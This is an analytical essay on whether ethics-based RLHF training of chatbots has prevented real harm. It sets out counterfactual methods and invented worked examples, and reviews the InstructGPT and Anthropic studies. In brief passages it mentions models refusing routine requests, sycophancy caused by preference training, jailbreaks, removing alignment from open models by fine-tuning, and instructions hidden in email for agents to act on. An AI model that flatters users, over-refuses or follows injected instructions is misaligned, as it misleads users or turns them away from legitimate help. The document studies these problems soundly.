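# Has ethics-based RLHF training of AI models prevented any concrete harm, and what evidence would settle it?

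## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and avoid being abusive, the last two in the hope that fewer people get hurt. Tests show a good deal about what trained models write but much less about whether anyone is better off, because a test ends once the model has answered.

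On 19 October 2024, a user called Roko asked on the discussion forum LessWrong what actual bad outcome "ethics-based" alignment had already prevented. Alignment is, loosely, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. By "ethics-based" Roko meant any optimisation of language models that aims to make them safer, more ethical or harmless. The question covered only models that already existed. The post received only seven points and sixteen comments, but the replies cover a fair spread of the answers people tend to give.

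Some commenters pointed to corporate embarrassments. Google's Gemini caused a row in February 2024 with its racially diverse pictures of historical figures, and one commenter recalled that this took billions off the company's market value. Another example was Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about refunds. Both cases show that firms have a financial stake in what their models produce, but neither helps much with the question. The airline's bot got a fact wrong, as someone pointed out in reply. The Gemini pictures came out of Google's own attempt to impose standards on its product (by cruder means than RLHF, another commenter guessed), so if anything they are a case of ethical tuning that went wrong.

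Two commenters pointed to Sydney, the erratic and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed users in early 2023. One believed that the underlying model had not yet gone through RLHF, and credited the training with preventing a repeat. The other expected that without such training chatbots would be more chaotic, less useful at work and less profitable. Roko replied that most office work has nothing to do with ethics, and that RLHF may even make a model less capable. When Roko asked what had concretely happened because of Sydney, the answer was bad publicity and lost money. Roko called that circular, arguing that Sydney frightened people only because they already worried about dangerous AI.

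The charge of circularity seems only partly fair. A user whom a chatbot insults or frightens has had a bad experience, whatever they think about AI risk. But that harm is small, and Roko was asking about larger ones. The closest reply was the case of a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen, after conversations with a chatbot companion on the app Replika. Roko thought the chatbot had gone along with a fantasy the man already had, but accepted the case as the right sort of example.

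These are all actual events, but a prevented harm leaves no event to report. At most, these cases suggest how badly trained models behave. Showing that the training prevented a harm takes further steps, which depend on what the training does to a model.

### How the training works

A developer starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word in a collection of articles, books and websites. It will continue a racist rant as readily as it will continue a recipe. It also doesn't reliably answer questions, and may respond to one by writing more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

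Usually, people then write sample conversations containing the kind of answer they want, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This supervised step teaches the model to respond like an assistant. Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and annotators, often crowdworkers, rank them. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) trace the most common ranking criteria, that an answer should be helpful, honest and harmless, to a 2021 proposal by Anthropic researchers.

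No company can pay people to judge every answer a model writes during training, so the rankings go into a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and the developer adjusts it until its scores reproduce the annotators' choices. In the standard formulation, where r is the score, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

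P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (Proximal Policy Optimisation is a common choice) adjusts the language model's weights, the internal numbers that fix its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they began with, so that training maximises, on average,

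r(answer) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β sets the price of drift. Without the penalty, models tend to find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. With it, the finished product stays fairly close to its ancestor. Most of what the base model picked up about chemistry or breaking into computers is still in the weights, and what has changed is mainly how readily it comes out.

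To train for harmlessness, the developer adds provocative prompts, such as requests for a slur or for a way into somebody else's account, and asks annotators which answer does less harm. Refusals, warnings and safe partial answers then earn higher scores. This objective conflicts with helpfulness, because an assistant that helps with everything will help with crimes, but avoiding anything that sounds risky makes it frustrating to use. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mention models that refuse to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", a routine computing question. If the developer leaves out only the harmlessness part, the result is a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse them.

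Human judges are slow and cost money. In 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model does much of the judging of harm, using written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and the developer trains it on the rewrites. Then a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the less harmful one, or the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The developer uses those choices instead of human rankings to train the reward model. By one estimate that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite, ranking by machine costs a tenth as much as ranking by people. Because the feedback no longer comes only from humans, "ethics-based training" is a more useful name than RLHF for any training after the base-model stage that aims to make a model harmless or ethical, whether people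 or models do the judging.

RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, not on what happens afterwards, and this matters a great deal for Roko's question. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and training then favours the actions they rate highly. For a chatbot, the action is a piece of text, and evaluators have to guess its consequences. An annotator comparing two replies to a question about fertiliser does not know who might send such a question or what that person would do next. LessWrong's reference entry *RLHF* likewise defines the training signal as human evaluation of outputs, used in place of labelled data or a true measure of reward. Training can therefore succeed completely by its own measure without anyone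 finding out whether it prevented any harm. Christiano does not think RLHF research has done harm overall, but he warns against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

### Training and the other safeguards

Roko's question covered both RLHF and restrictive system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Companies also use filters to scan what users type and what the model writes, have teams look for patterns of abuse in the logs, and can close accounts. People often call all of these measures together "alignment" or "safety" and give RLHF the credit.

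Unlike filters, monitoring and the threat of a ban, training changes the model's weights. If a company publishes those weights, anyone who downloads them gets the effects of the training without the other safeguards, and a person with some skill can remove those effects by training the model further. When the company runs the model itself, all the safeguards operate together, and a user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell which one produced it.

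Suppose a fraudster gets a chatbot to write forty phishing emails before the company notices and bans the account. The ban protects any potential victims spared after that, since the model complied all forty times. If the model had refused the first request, the credit would go to its training, provided that the model would have complied without that training and that no filter would have blocked the emails.

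That last proviso causes a problem when safeguards overlap. Suppose the training and a filter would each have been enough to stop a given request. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still stops the request. By a strict counterfactual test (a comparison with what would have happened under the alternative), neither layer prevented the harm, although the two together plainly did. Defenders of the training can reasonably object that this understates its contribution, and sceptics can just as reasonably reply that a company with a good filter could have done without the training. The two sides can avoid talking past each other by stating which other safeguards they assume would stay in place without the training.

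The answer also depends on which model the ethics-trained one is compared with. For most purposes, a helpful-only model is a fairer comparison than a base model, because it has the same knowledge and follows instructions as readily as the ethics-trained model, but without the ethics-based training. A base model hasn't been trained either to follow instructions or to refuse them, so if it gives a would-be poisoner a useless answer, that doesn't show that ethics-based training was unnecessary.

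### Three conditions

Anyone who claims that the training prevented a particular harm has to show three things.

**The untrained model would have answered differently.** This is the easiest condition to check, since a developer can give both versions the same requests and compare their answers. Some popular examples already fail it. A model trained to refuse bomb-making instructions may misstate an airline's refund policy just as confidently as a model without that training.

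**The different answer would have led to harm.** Many people ask alarming questions out of curiosity, for a novel, or to see what the chatbot will do. Among the few with bad intentions, some would never act, and some would act and fail whatever a chatbot told them. The answer may also be wrong. The relevant measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success from having the model's help. For harms to the user, the equivalent question is whether the model's words changed what the user did or suffered. Roko's doubt about the crossbow case concerns this condition. If the man already had his plan, the chatbot's encouragement may have added a lot or nothing, and the fact that they talked does not show which.

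**No substitute would have supplied the same thing.** A refusal doesn't prevent harm if the user can get the same help just as easily from another model, a search engine or a knowledgeable acquaintance. If the alternatives are slower or worse, some users will give up and others will do less damage. A refusal that only delays a crime by a month also has some benefit.

All three conditions must hold for training to have prevented harm, so any calculation of prevented harm multiplies them. A test in which a trained model refuses nearly everything and a helpful-only model refuses nearly nothing is strong evidence for the first condition but provides no evidence for the other two. Much of the enthusiasm for RLHF rests on results of that kind. Sceptics also need evidence when they say "they would have found it elsewhere", because that is an empirical claim about what people do after a refusal.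 The existence of an alternative somewhere on the internet does not prove that a particular fifteen-year-old or swindler would have found it and used it.

Substitution may decide the whole question when misuse is deliberate, but it matters much less when the harm would be accidental. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay and isn't abused by it will not look for abuse elsewhere. In such cases the third condition is more or less automatically met, and the dispute is about the other two.

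### Accidents, casual misuse and determined attackers

*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and the philosopher Lazar, divides the problem in this way. It probably dates from 2023, since it still calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name the company dropped in February 2024. They define "alignment" a little more broadly than ethics-based training because they include writing prompts, but they treat filters as separate.

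Their case for the training begins with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. It could already write homework essays, but they argue that it didn't reach ordinary consumers because it produced offensive stereotypes at the slightest provocation, such as when researchers began a sentence with "Two Muslims walked into a". In their view, RLHF "very substantially" solved that problem and so made a consumer industry possible, though users can still deliberately trick a trained chatbot into vile output. They contrast this with Galactica, a model that Meta released a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. They allow that some aligned chatbots have still been harmful, and that alignment cannot rescue a product whose whole concept is creepy.

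This is persuasive evidence that RLHF changed the models' output, but it has a gap as evidence that RLHF prevented harm. If, as the paper's own history suggests, no company could have released a chatbot to the public without RLHF, then in a world without it hardly anybody would talk to chatbots or be insulted by one. The training seems to have averted millions of unpleasant conversations only if we compare today's products with the same products, with the same number of users, running on worse-behaved models. That comparison is sensible, and probably the right one for models already in use, but the total amount of harm prevented depends on choosing it.

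Narayanan and colleagues call alignment pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget. A government looking for unknown flaws in software can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can take an open model (one whose weights are public) and pay someone to remove the alignment through further training. Models altered this way were already available when the paper was written, and research at the time suggested that customers could remove alignment from closed models in much the same way. The paper concludes that society should defend the places attackers target, such as social media platforms and software code, and should not rely on model alignment against catastrophic risks unless there are fundamental breakthroughs.

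This argument depends almost entirely on how well other models can substitute for the leading ones. The paper's claim that scams and disinformation do not need a state-of-the-art model is plausible, but it gives less attention to people with money, bad intentions and little expertise who want help with something difficult. For them, it makes a large difference whether the best model anyone can download is as capable as the best one behind a company's login, and that gap changes with every release. A leading model that explained to anyone how to make anthrax would also reach many people who would never have hired an engineer to modify an open one.

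Narayanan and colleagues place the casual adversary between the unsuspecting user and the funded attacker. Their example is a teenager who uses a chatbot to write dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. Such users "use products, not technologies", so they will not install an open model and modify it. Training does help against them, as one defence among several. A company that runs its own chatbot can also hide the settings that make a model easier to manipulate, and scan for the strings of gibberish that some attacks rely on. Training makes abuse take more effort and helps the other defences work better. Unlike a fixed list of banned topics, it can sometimes enable a model to recognise a harmful use that its developers never thought of.

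The paper compares alignment to content moderation on social media, where single failures are frequent and mostly minor. For a plain chatbot, it rejects the comparison with software security, where one failure can be disastrous. But once a model can read somebody's email, an attacker can hide instructions in a message and have the model carry them out. The paper calls it "extremely dubious" to make alignment the main defence in that case. It also predicts that the moderation analogy will weaken as AI systems gain autonomy.

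Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues are harsher. In their 2024 paper they grant that RLHF has improved language models' performance and made their output more predictable, but they deny that it makes systems safer. They first criticise the training target. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and comparing two answers can only identify the less harmful one, which may still be bad. Workers also have reason to guess what a largely American set of employers wants to hear. The second criticism concerns side effects. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on preferences encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to echo the user's views rather than tell the truth. A warm, human-sounding manner may also lead users to trust a machine as a confidant. Both criticisms rest on a principle from the engineering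 of dangerous systems, that safety depends on people, institutions and technology together and cannot be guaranteed by adjusting one component. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025), accordingly gives RLHF a place within a broader design that spans institutions and processes.

Their argument is conceptual, with no count of harms on either side, and a vague target does not rule out good results. Annotators who disagree about the meaning of "harmless" can still agree that a refusal is better than a recipe for nerve gas. The side effects are a more serious objection. If the training makes a chatbot gentler with most users but more agreeable to one who is planning something terrible, the harms it causes have to be subtracted from the harms it prevents. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also raise the practical difficulty that companies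 keep changing their commercial models without public notice, so a model may change before an outside researcher can finish isolating the effect of the training.

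## How is a prevented harm calculated?

If a man asks a chatbot to help him defraud pensioners and it refuses, the effect of its training is the difference between what happens after the refusal and what would have happened if he had sent the same request to the same model without the training. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because only one takes place. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) therefore separates the question of what an intervention tends to do from the question of whether it made the difference in one known case. Data on large groups can answer the first question. The second is much harder, and group data can usually only narrow the answer to a range of probabilities. The realistic answer to Roko's request for a concrete prevented harm is therefore an estimate for a group, even though the request sounds like it is for a single case.

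### A formula and an invented example

For deliberate misuse, the estimate is a product of four factors:

prevented harms = harmful requests × fall in compliance × share of refused users who find no substitute × chance that the help leads to harm

Compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers usefully. The fall in compliance is how much lower that share is with the training than without it.

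Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that a chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests in a year. Without the training it would help with 90% of them, and with the training it helps with 10%, so the training turns 80,000 answers into refusals. After a refusal, 30% of users give up and the rest find equally good help elsewhere. One answer in a thousand leads to a harm. Then

100,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 24

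and the training has prevented 24 harms. If 99% of users find a substitute instead of 70%, the result is 0.8. The developer's tests would look the same in both cases, with compliance down from 90% to 10%, yet the training does thirty times as much good in one as in the other.

Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any one of them throws the result off by the same factor. Compliance is fairly easy to measure. The chance that help leads to harm is much harder to measure, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

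Filling in the formula with averages from different groups of people is also a mistake. The last factor has to be the chance of harm among users who would give up after a refusal. These users may be mostly idle or curious, while people with a serious plan keep looking. If only one in 10,000 answers to users who give up would have led to harm, the estimate falls from 24 to 2.4. Using an average can also make the estimate too low, since someone in a crisis may ask only once and be at much higher risk than the average user.

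### Credit when safeguards overlap

Now suppose we add a filter that catches 80% of the harmful answers a model writes, and that users it blocks behave like users the model refuses. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if we count all harms, including those that users cause with help from elsewhere.

| Safeguards in place | Harmful answers that reach users | Harms | Prevented, compared with neither |
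|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90,000 | 97 | – |
| Filter only | 18,000 | 75.4 | 21.6 |
| Training only | 10,000 | 73 | 24 |
| Both | 2,000 | 70.6 | 26.4 |

With neither safeguard, the 90,000 answers lead to 90 harms. The model fails to help with the remaining 10,000 requests, but 7,000 of those users get help elsewhere and cause another 7 harms. The other rows use the same calculation.

The number of harms the training prevents depends on whether the company already has a filter running. Without the filter, the training would prevent 24 harms. With it, the training would prevent only 4.8 more, raising the total from 21.6 to 26.4. One way to divide the credit is to average over the two possible orders, which gives the training 14.4 and the filter 12. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total, but they don't predict the effect of a change. Adding or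 removing the training would change the number of harms by either 24 or 4.8, not by 14.4.

The training stops 4.8 harms that the filter would miss, the filter stops 2.4 that the training would miss, and either one alone would stop the remaining 19.2. How to divide credit for those 19.2 is a matter of convention, and more data would not settle it, because the table already contains every relevant fact about this invented company. For a company deciding whether to drop the training and keep the filter, the relevant figure is 4.8. For a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, and so will have no filter, it is 24, the total that the training would stop by itself.

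The example also assumes that the filter works equally well on the output of both versions of the model. In practice, a user may disguise a request in a way that gets past both the training and the filter. The filter would then add less than 2.4 to a trained model.

A dispute in the comments on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was about the same problem. Christiano objected that his main critic attributed such large effects to so many causes of the boom in AI investment that they would add up to far more than the whole boom. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects often add up to more than the total. If two people found a company and neither would have done so without the other, each is counterfactually responsible for the whole company, so their contributions add up to twice the total.

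A filter and a trained model at the same company have the opposite relation. Removing them one at a time loses 4.8 and 2.4, which together come to much less than 26.4. Training at rival companies, however, does resemble the two founders. If two equally good chatbots are the only places to get help with some crime, and both refuse, users would go to whichever company dropped its training, so the whole benefit can be credited to each company's training. The share of users who find a substitute therefore depends partly on what other developers do. If both chatbots comply, a company that starts training its own to refuse may prevent almost nothing, because its users can turn to the other one. A regulator that required both companies to train their chatbots to refuse would secure the whole benefit.

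### Why the total can be known when no single case can

If somebody randomly assigned 200,000 harmful requests, half to the trained model and half to the untrained one, with no filter on either, and traced every harm, they would count about 73 harms from the trained model and 97 from the untrained one. The risk ratio is 73/97, or 0.75, and the prevented fraction is one minus this ratio, about 25%. This would be excellent evidence that the training had prevented roughly 24 harms. But nobody could name the people it saved, because the requests that would otherwise have harmed them would be among the 99,927 sent to the trained model that led to no harm.

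For individual cases, Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use a quantity called the probability of necessity. It starts from an exposure and a bad outcome that both occurred, and gives the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure. Here the exposure is a model that lacks the training:

PN = P(no harm with the training, given that the model lacked it and harm followed)

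Even a perfect randomised trial can only narrow PN to a range. If the training lowers the risk and nothing else differs between the groups, PN is at least the prevented fraction, and for rare harms it can be as high as 100%. In the example, the chance that the training would have spared a person hurt through the untrained model is between 25% and 100%.

The range is wide because the trial only yields totals. The training may have spared 24 of the 97 victims and changed nothing for the other 73, but it could in principle have spared all 97 and hurt 73 other people. Both cases would produce the same counts. Getting exactly 25% requires assuming that the training never hurts anyone who would have been safe without it, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. That assumption is doubtful for a method that can also make chatbots more likely to agree with their users.

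Most claims about prevented harm start from the reverse case, in which the model had the training, it refused, and no harm followed. The probability of sufficiency, as Tian and Pearl call it, is the chance that harm would have followed in such a case without the training. In the example, under monotonicity, it is 24 in 99,927, or about one in 4,200. So even if the training works exactly as supposed, a request picked from those that ended without harm would almost certainly have ended that way anyway. A screenshot of a chatbot refusing to help a poisoner is therefore weak evidence that the training saved a life, unless more is known about the person who asked.

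Knowing more about a case can narrow the range. Dawid and Musio show how to do this with facts about an individual or about similar people, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) continues this work by using incomplete knowledge of how the causes connect. For a chatbot user, the useful facts might be whether he already had the materials and whether he tried another model afterwards. Some uncertainty usually remains, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that this is true even with the best possible data on groups and some very strong assumptions.

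Courts have long faced this problem. Dawid and Musio describe a case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that the drug could cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual women. The court found the first point unproven for the three lower doses and open to consideration for the highest, but it did not accept the second in either of the two test cases. Courts often look for an exposure that at least doubles the risk, because PN must then exceed 50%, which is enough for "more probable than not". In the example, lacking the training raises the risk by only a third (97/73), so a victim who sued the company could not win on the statistics alone. The company couldn't use them to prove its innocence either, because an increase short of doubling does not show that PN is below 50%.

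Tian and Pearl also give an invented lawsuit in which combining two kinds of data settles a single case. A man died after taking a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which by the simple calculation gives a 12.5% chance that the drug was to blame. Outside the trial, half of all patients chose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them died, against 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it. Deaths among the avoiders therefore came to 14 in 1,000 of all patients. According to the trial, that is also how many would die if nobody took the drug, so the avoiders account for all of those deaths. None of the people who chose the drug and died would have died without it, so the drug did kill the man. Real data will rarely give such a definite answer. But people who seek out a chatbot that never refuses are not a random sample of users either, and researchers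 who ran a trial assigning chatbots at random would learn more if they also knew which users choose which chatbot.

### Harms that the training causes

Comparing totals gives a net figure, which can leave out harms that are offset by benefits. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered without it, and they make up 10% of all patients.

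To separate the two treatments, Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let U measure how well off a person is. Then

harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U as things turned out)

benefit = average of max(0, U as things turned out − U under the default)

The average covers the outcomes that might have happened under the default, given everything known about the case. Setting negative values to zero keeps gains in one possible outcome from cancelling losses in another. With survival worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, and comparing survival rates can reveal only this difference.

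Likewise, a count of victims would not distinguish a version of ethics-based training that prevents 24 harms and causes none from one that prevents 40 and causes 16, say by flattering people who are losing touch with reality or by refusing to give urgent medical information. The four-factor formula counts only the harms that refusals prevent, so anyone who uses it has to separately estimate the harms the training causes and subtract them.

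An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* discusses a theft that closely resembles substitution. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob, even though he would have lost the clubs anyway. The paper calculates two quantities. The direct harm keeps Eve's behavior as it actually was, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have his clubs, and Alice harmed him. The total harm is zero, because it includes the theft Eve would have committed if Alice hadn't.

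A chatbot is in Alice's position when it writes a phishing email that the user could have got just as easily elsewhere. Someone who thinks a company should not take part in fraud has a reason to want the chatbot to refuse, whatever other chatbots would do. But if the fraudster then gets the email from another chatbot, the refusal spares no victim, and Roko's question is about total harm.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a rival definition based on a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms somebody if it is an actual cause of their ending up below that level. Richens and colleagues object that this counts too many actions as harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, whom enemy snipers would have shot whatever the officer did. The rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. The objection seems right for counting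 prevented harms, because attempting the rescue would not have saved him.

### Marginal risk

The debate over open models has its own version of this comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much such models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already make possible. They call this the marginal risk, and they set out six steps for assessing it:

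1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They say the studies are not enough on their own to show that open models have increased the risk to society, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

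They also work through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated search for software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of people who have not consented to them. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but that took more skill, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them with cruder techniques. Open image generators allowed people with no particular skill to make pictures of a specific person, and many of these programs run on a phone or laptop. This second case concerns image generators, so it is not direct evidence about chatbots.

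Training a chatbot to refuse can prevent at most its marginal risk, which is the harm the untrained chatbot would add to what would happen without it. In the invented example, if the chatbot did not exist, 70,000 of the 100,000 people would find help elsewhere and cause 70 harms. The untrained chatbot raises the total to 97, so its marginal risk is 27 harms, and training it to refuse could prevent at most 27. Teaching a model to refuse prevents nothing if the untrained model would add nothing to what criminals can already do. Existing defences also lower the chance that a chatbot's help leads to harm. For example, a spam filter can delete phishing emails whether a person or a chatbot wrote them.

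Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot deal with unforeseen dangers. Adoption has also been slow. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm will follow, because users can later weaken an open model's protections by training it further. Any estimate of substitution therefore needs a date. A refusal that left fraudsters with no alternative one year may prevent no fraud the next, once someone has published an equally capable model without the training.

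### Which world without the training?

All the calculations so far compare the trained chatbot with a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not learned to refuse. Other baselines give different results. If a base model, which often rambles instead of answering, would give usable help with 30% of the harmful requests, the training prevents only 6 harms relative to that model (100,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.001). If the alternative is that no mass-market chatbot exists, the trained chatbot adds three harms, because the total rises from 70 without the product to 73 with it. These figures exclude any harm to ordinary users who meant no ill, and any good that chatbots do.

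These results come from the same invented facts and do not contradict one another. In an appendix, *Counterfactual harm* treats the default action as part of the question and notes that no single default suits every situation. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but a shop assistant does harm him by keeping clubs he has already paid for. For a company deciding whether to teach its next chatbot to refuse, the natural default is the helpful-only model it would otherwise sell. For a developer choosing which weights to publish, a base model is a sensible comparison. The world without chatbots is relevant to someone judging whether the invention of RLHF was a good thing.

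Dawid and Musio describe a case where the obvious baseline gives an absurd result. American states sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, arguing that the companies should have disclosed the dangers as soon as they knew of them. But if they had, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The lawsuits seem to require a comparison with an imaginary world in which people lived exactly as long as they did but in better health. Removing the training while keeping the number of chatbot users fixed is a similarly artificial comparison. It isolates the training's effect on each conversation, but the world it describes might never have existed.

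Whether people would have had chatbots without RLHF depends on how much RLHF contributed to their success, which Christiano and his critics argued about at length in early 2023. In his essay, Christiano responds to the criticism that research on RLHF brought dangerous AI closer by making AI profitable. If people would not have had chatbots without RLHF, then it also exposed them to the everyday harms that chatbots still cause.

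The main critic, whom Christiano calls Oliver, held that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had added around $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less to profits. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anybody could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He argued that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF before long anyway. He cited two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, and reported only modest differences between them. A commenter who had tried the supervised model found its dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better. Others noted that the two models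 might differ in more than RLHF. The two sides moved closer on the investment estimate after Oliver explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised that total by 2–5%.

Sydney, Microsoft's hostile chatbot persona, appeared during the argument. Oliver relied on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, treated it as a test of what happens without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". Someone replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another comment suggested that RLHF has little effect on the quality of a model's good answers but a larger effect on how often it produces terrible ones, and that companies base release decisions largely on that frequency. The commenter called this a fairly uninformed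 guess, but it would explain how Christiano could see small differences in ordinary use while a company saw a difference large enough to determine whether it could release the model.

If Christiano is right that other methods would have done nearly the same job, RLHF in particular deserves little credit for preventing harm and little blame for exposing people to it. Ethics-based training as a whole could still matter, since it includes training a model to imitate polite refusals. Its effect depends on whether companies would have sold the public a capable chatbot that had never learned to refuse. Oliver thought that controversial output had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, which suggests that companies would have held back. Christiano replied that the biggest problem had been that the models were much weaker. On his view, a capable chatbot that never learned to refuse might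 well have found a market, and the right comparison would be the helpful-only model, which gives 24 prevented harms in the example.

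## How much does the training change what models say?

The fall in compliance is the easiest to measure of the four factors in the formula for prevented harm. Researchers can give the same prompts to two versions of one model, one with the training and one without. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a comparison of roughly this kind in the spring of 2022. The models are long obsolete, but both companies explained in detail what they had trained and what they compared it with.

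### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs, mostly on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's online test page. Contractors also compared answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

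Some of that gain needed no training. GPT-3 follows instructions much better when the request comes after a few well-chosen examples, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good set, and the team used the best one. InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with these examples, down from 85% without them. In the preference formula used for reward models, 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points and 71% to a lead of 0.9, so by this measure the examples closed about half the gap. Supervised training on the sample answers closed more of it, and reinforcement learning closed the rest.

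Customers mostly wanted stories, ideas and answers to questions, so these preferences reveal little about harm. To test for harmful output, Ouyang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that range from innocent to offensive. They had three large models continue 1,729 of them, and both contractors and an automatic scoring tool rated the results. With an added instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The model with only the supervised training was the least toxic, but its continuations also fitted the openings worst, which may mean it wrote very short or broken text. On two standard tests for stereotypes, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

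This is expected given how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when a user asked for something potentially harmful, because the researchers had decided to leave the hard choices about refusals for later work. The researchers write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it usually follows an instruction even if doing so could lead to real-world harm. InstructGPT is therefore much closer to a helpful-only model than to an ethics-trained one, so its paper is the wrong one to cite as proof that RLHF makes models harmless.

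On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Air Canada's chatbot trouble began with a false statement about refunds, so a reduction of this size could well spare some customers a loss. That benefit would come from RLHF in general and hardly at all from its ethical content.

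### Adding harmlessness

Anthropic's researchers did train for harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For the first set, of about 118,000, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary writing tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the second, of about 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery (a practice called red-teaming), and chose the more harmful reply.

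Bai and colleagues then trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only models "far easier to red-team", while the models trained on both were still very helpful and much less harmful. Both kinds of model came from the same process, and crowdworkers used them in the same interface, so the harmlessness data is the most likely cause of the difference. This is close to the comparison needed to answer Roko's question, and it supports the first of the three conditions, that the model would have answered differently without the training.

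A side result explains why the difference was so large. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at recognising the less harmful of two replies, which means it tended to score the more harmful one higher. Reinforcement learning on such scores would push a model towards helping with robberies, and InstructGPT's toxicity on request fits the same pattern. Harmlessness training therefore works in part by undoing a danger that helpfulness training creates. Its benefit looks larger in comparison with a helpful-only model than with a base model, which was never trained to comply with requests.

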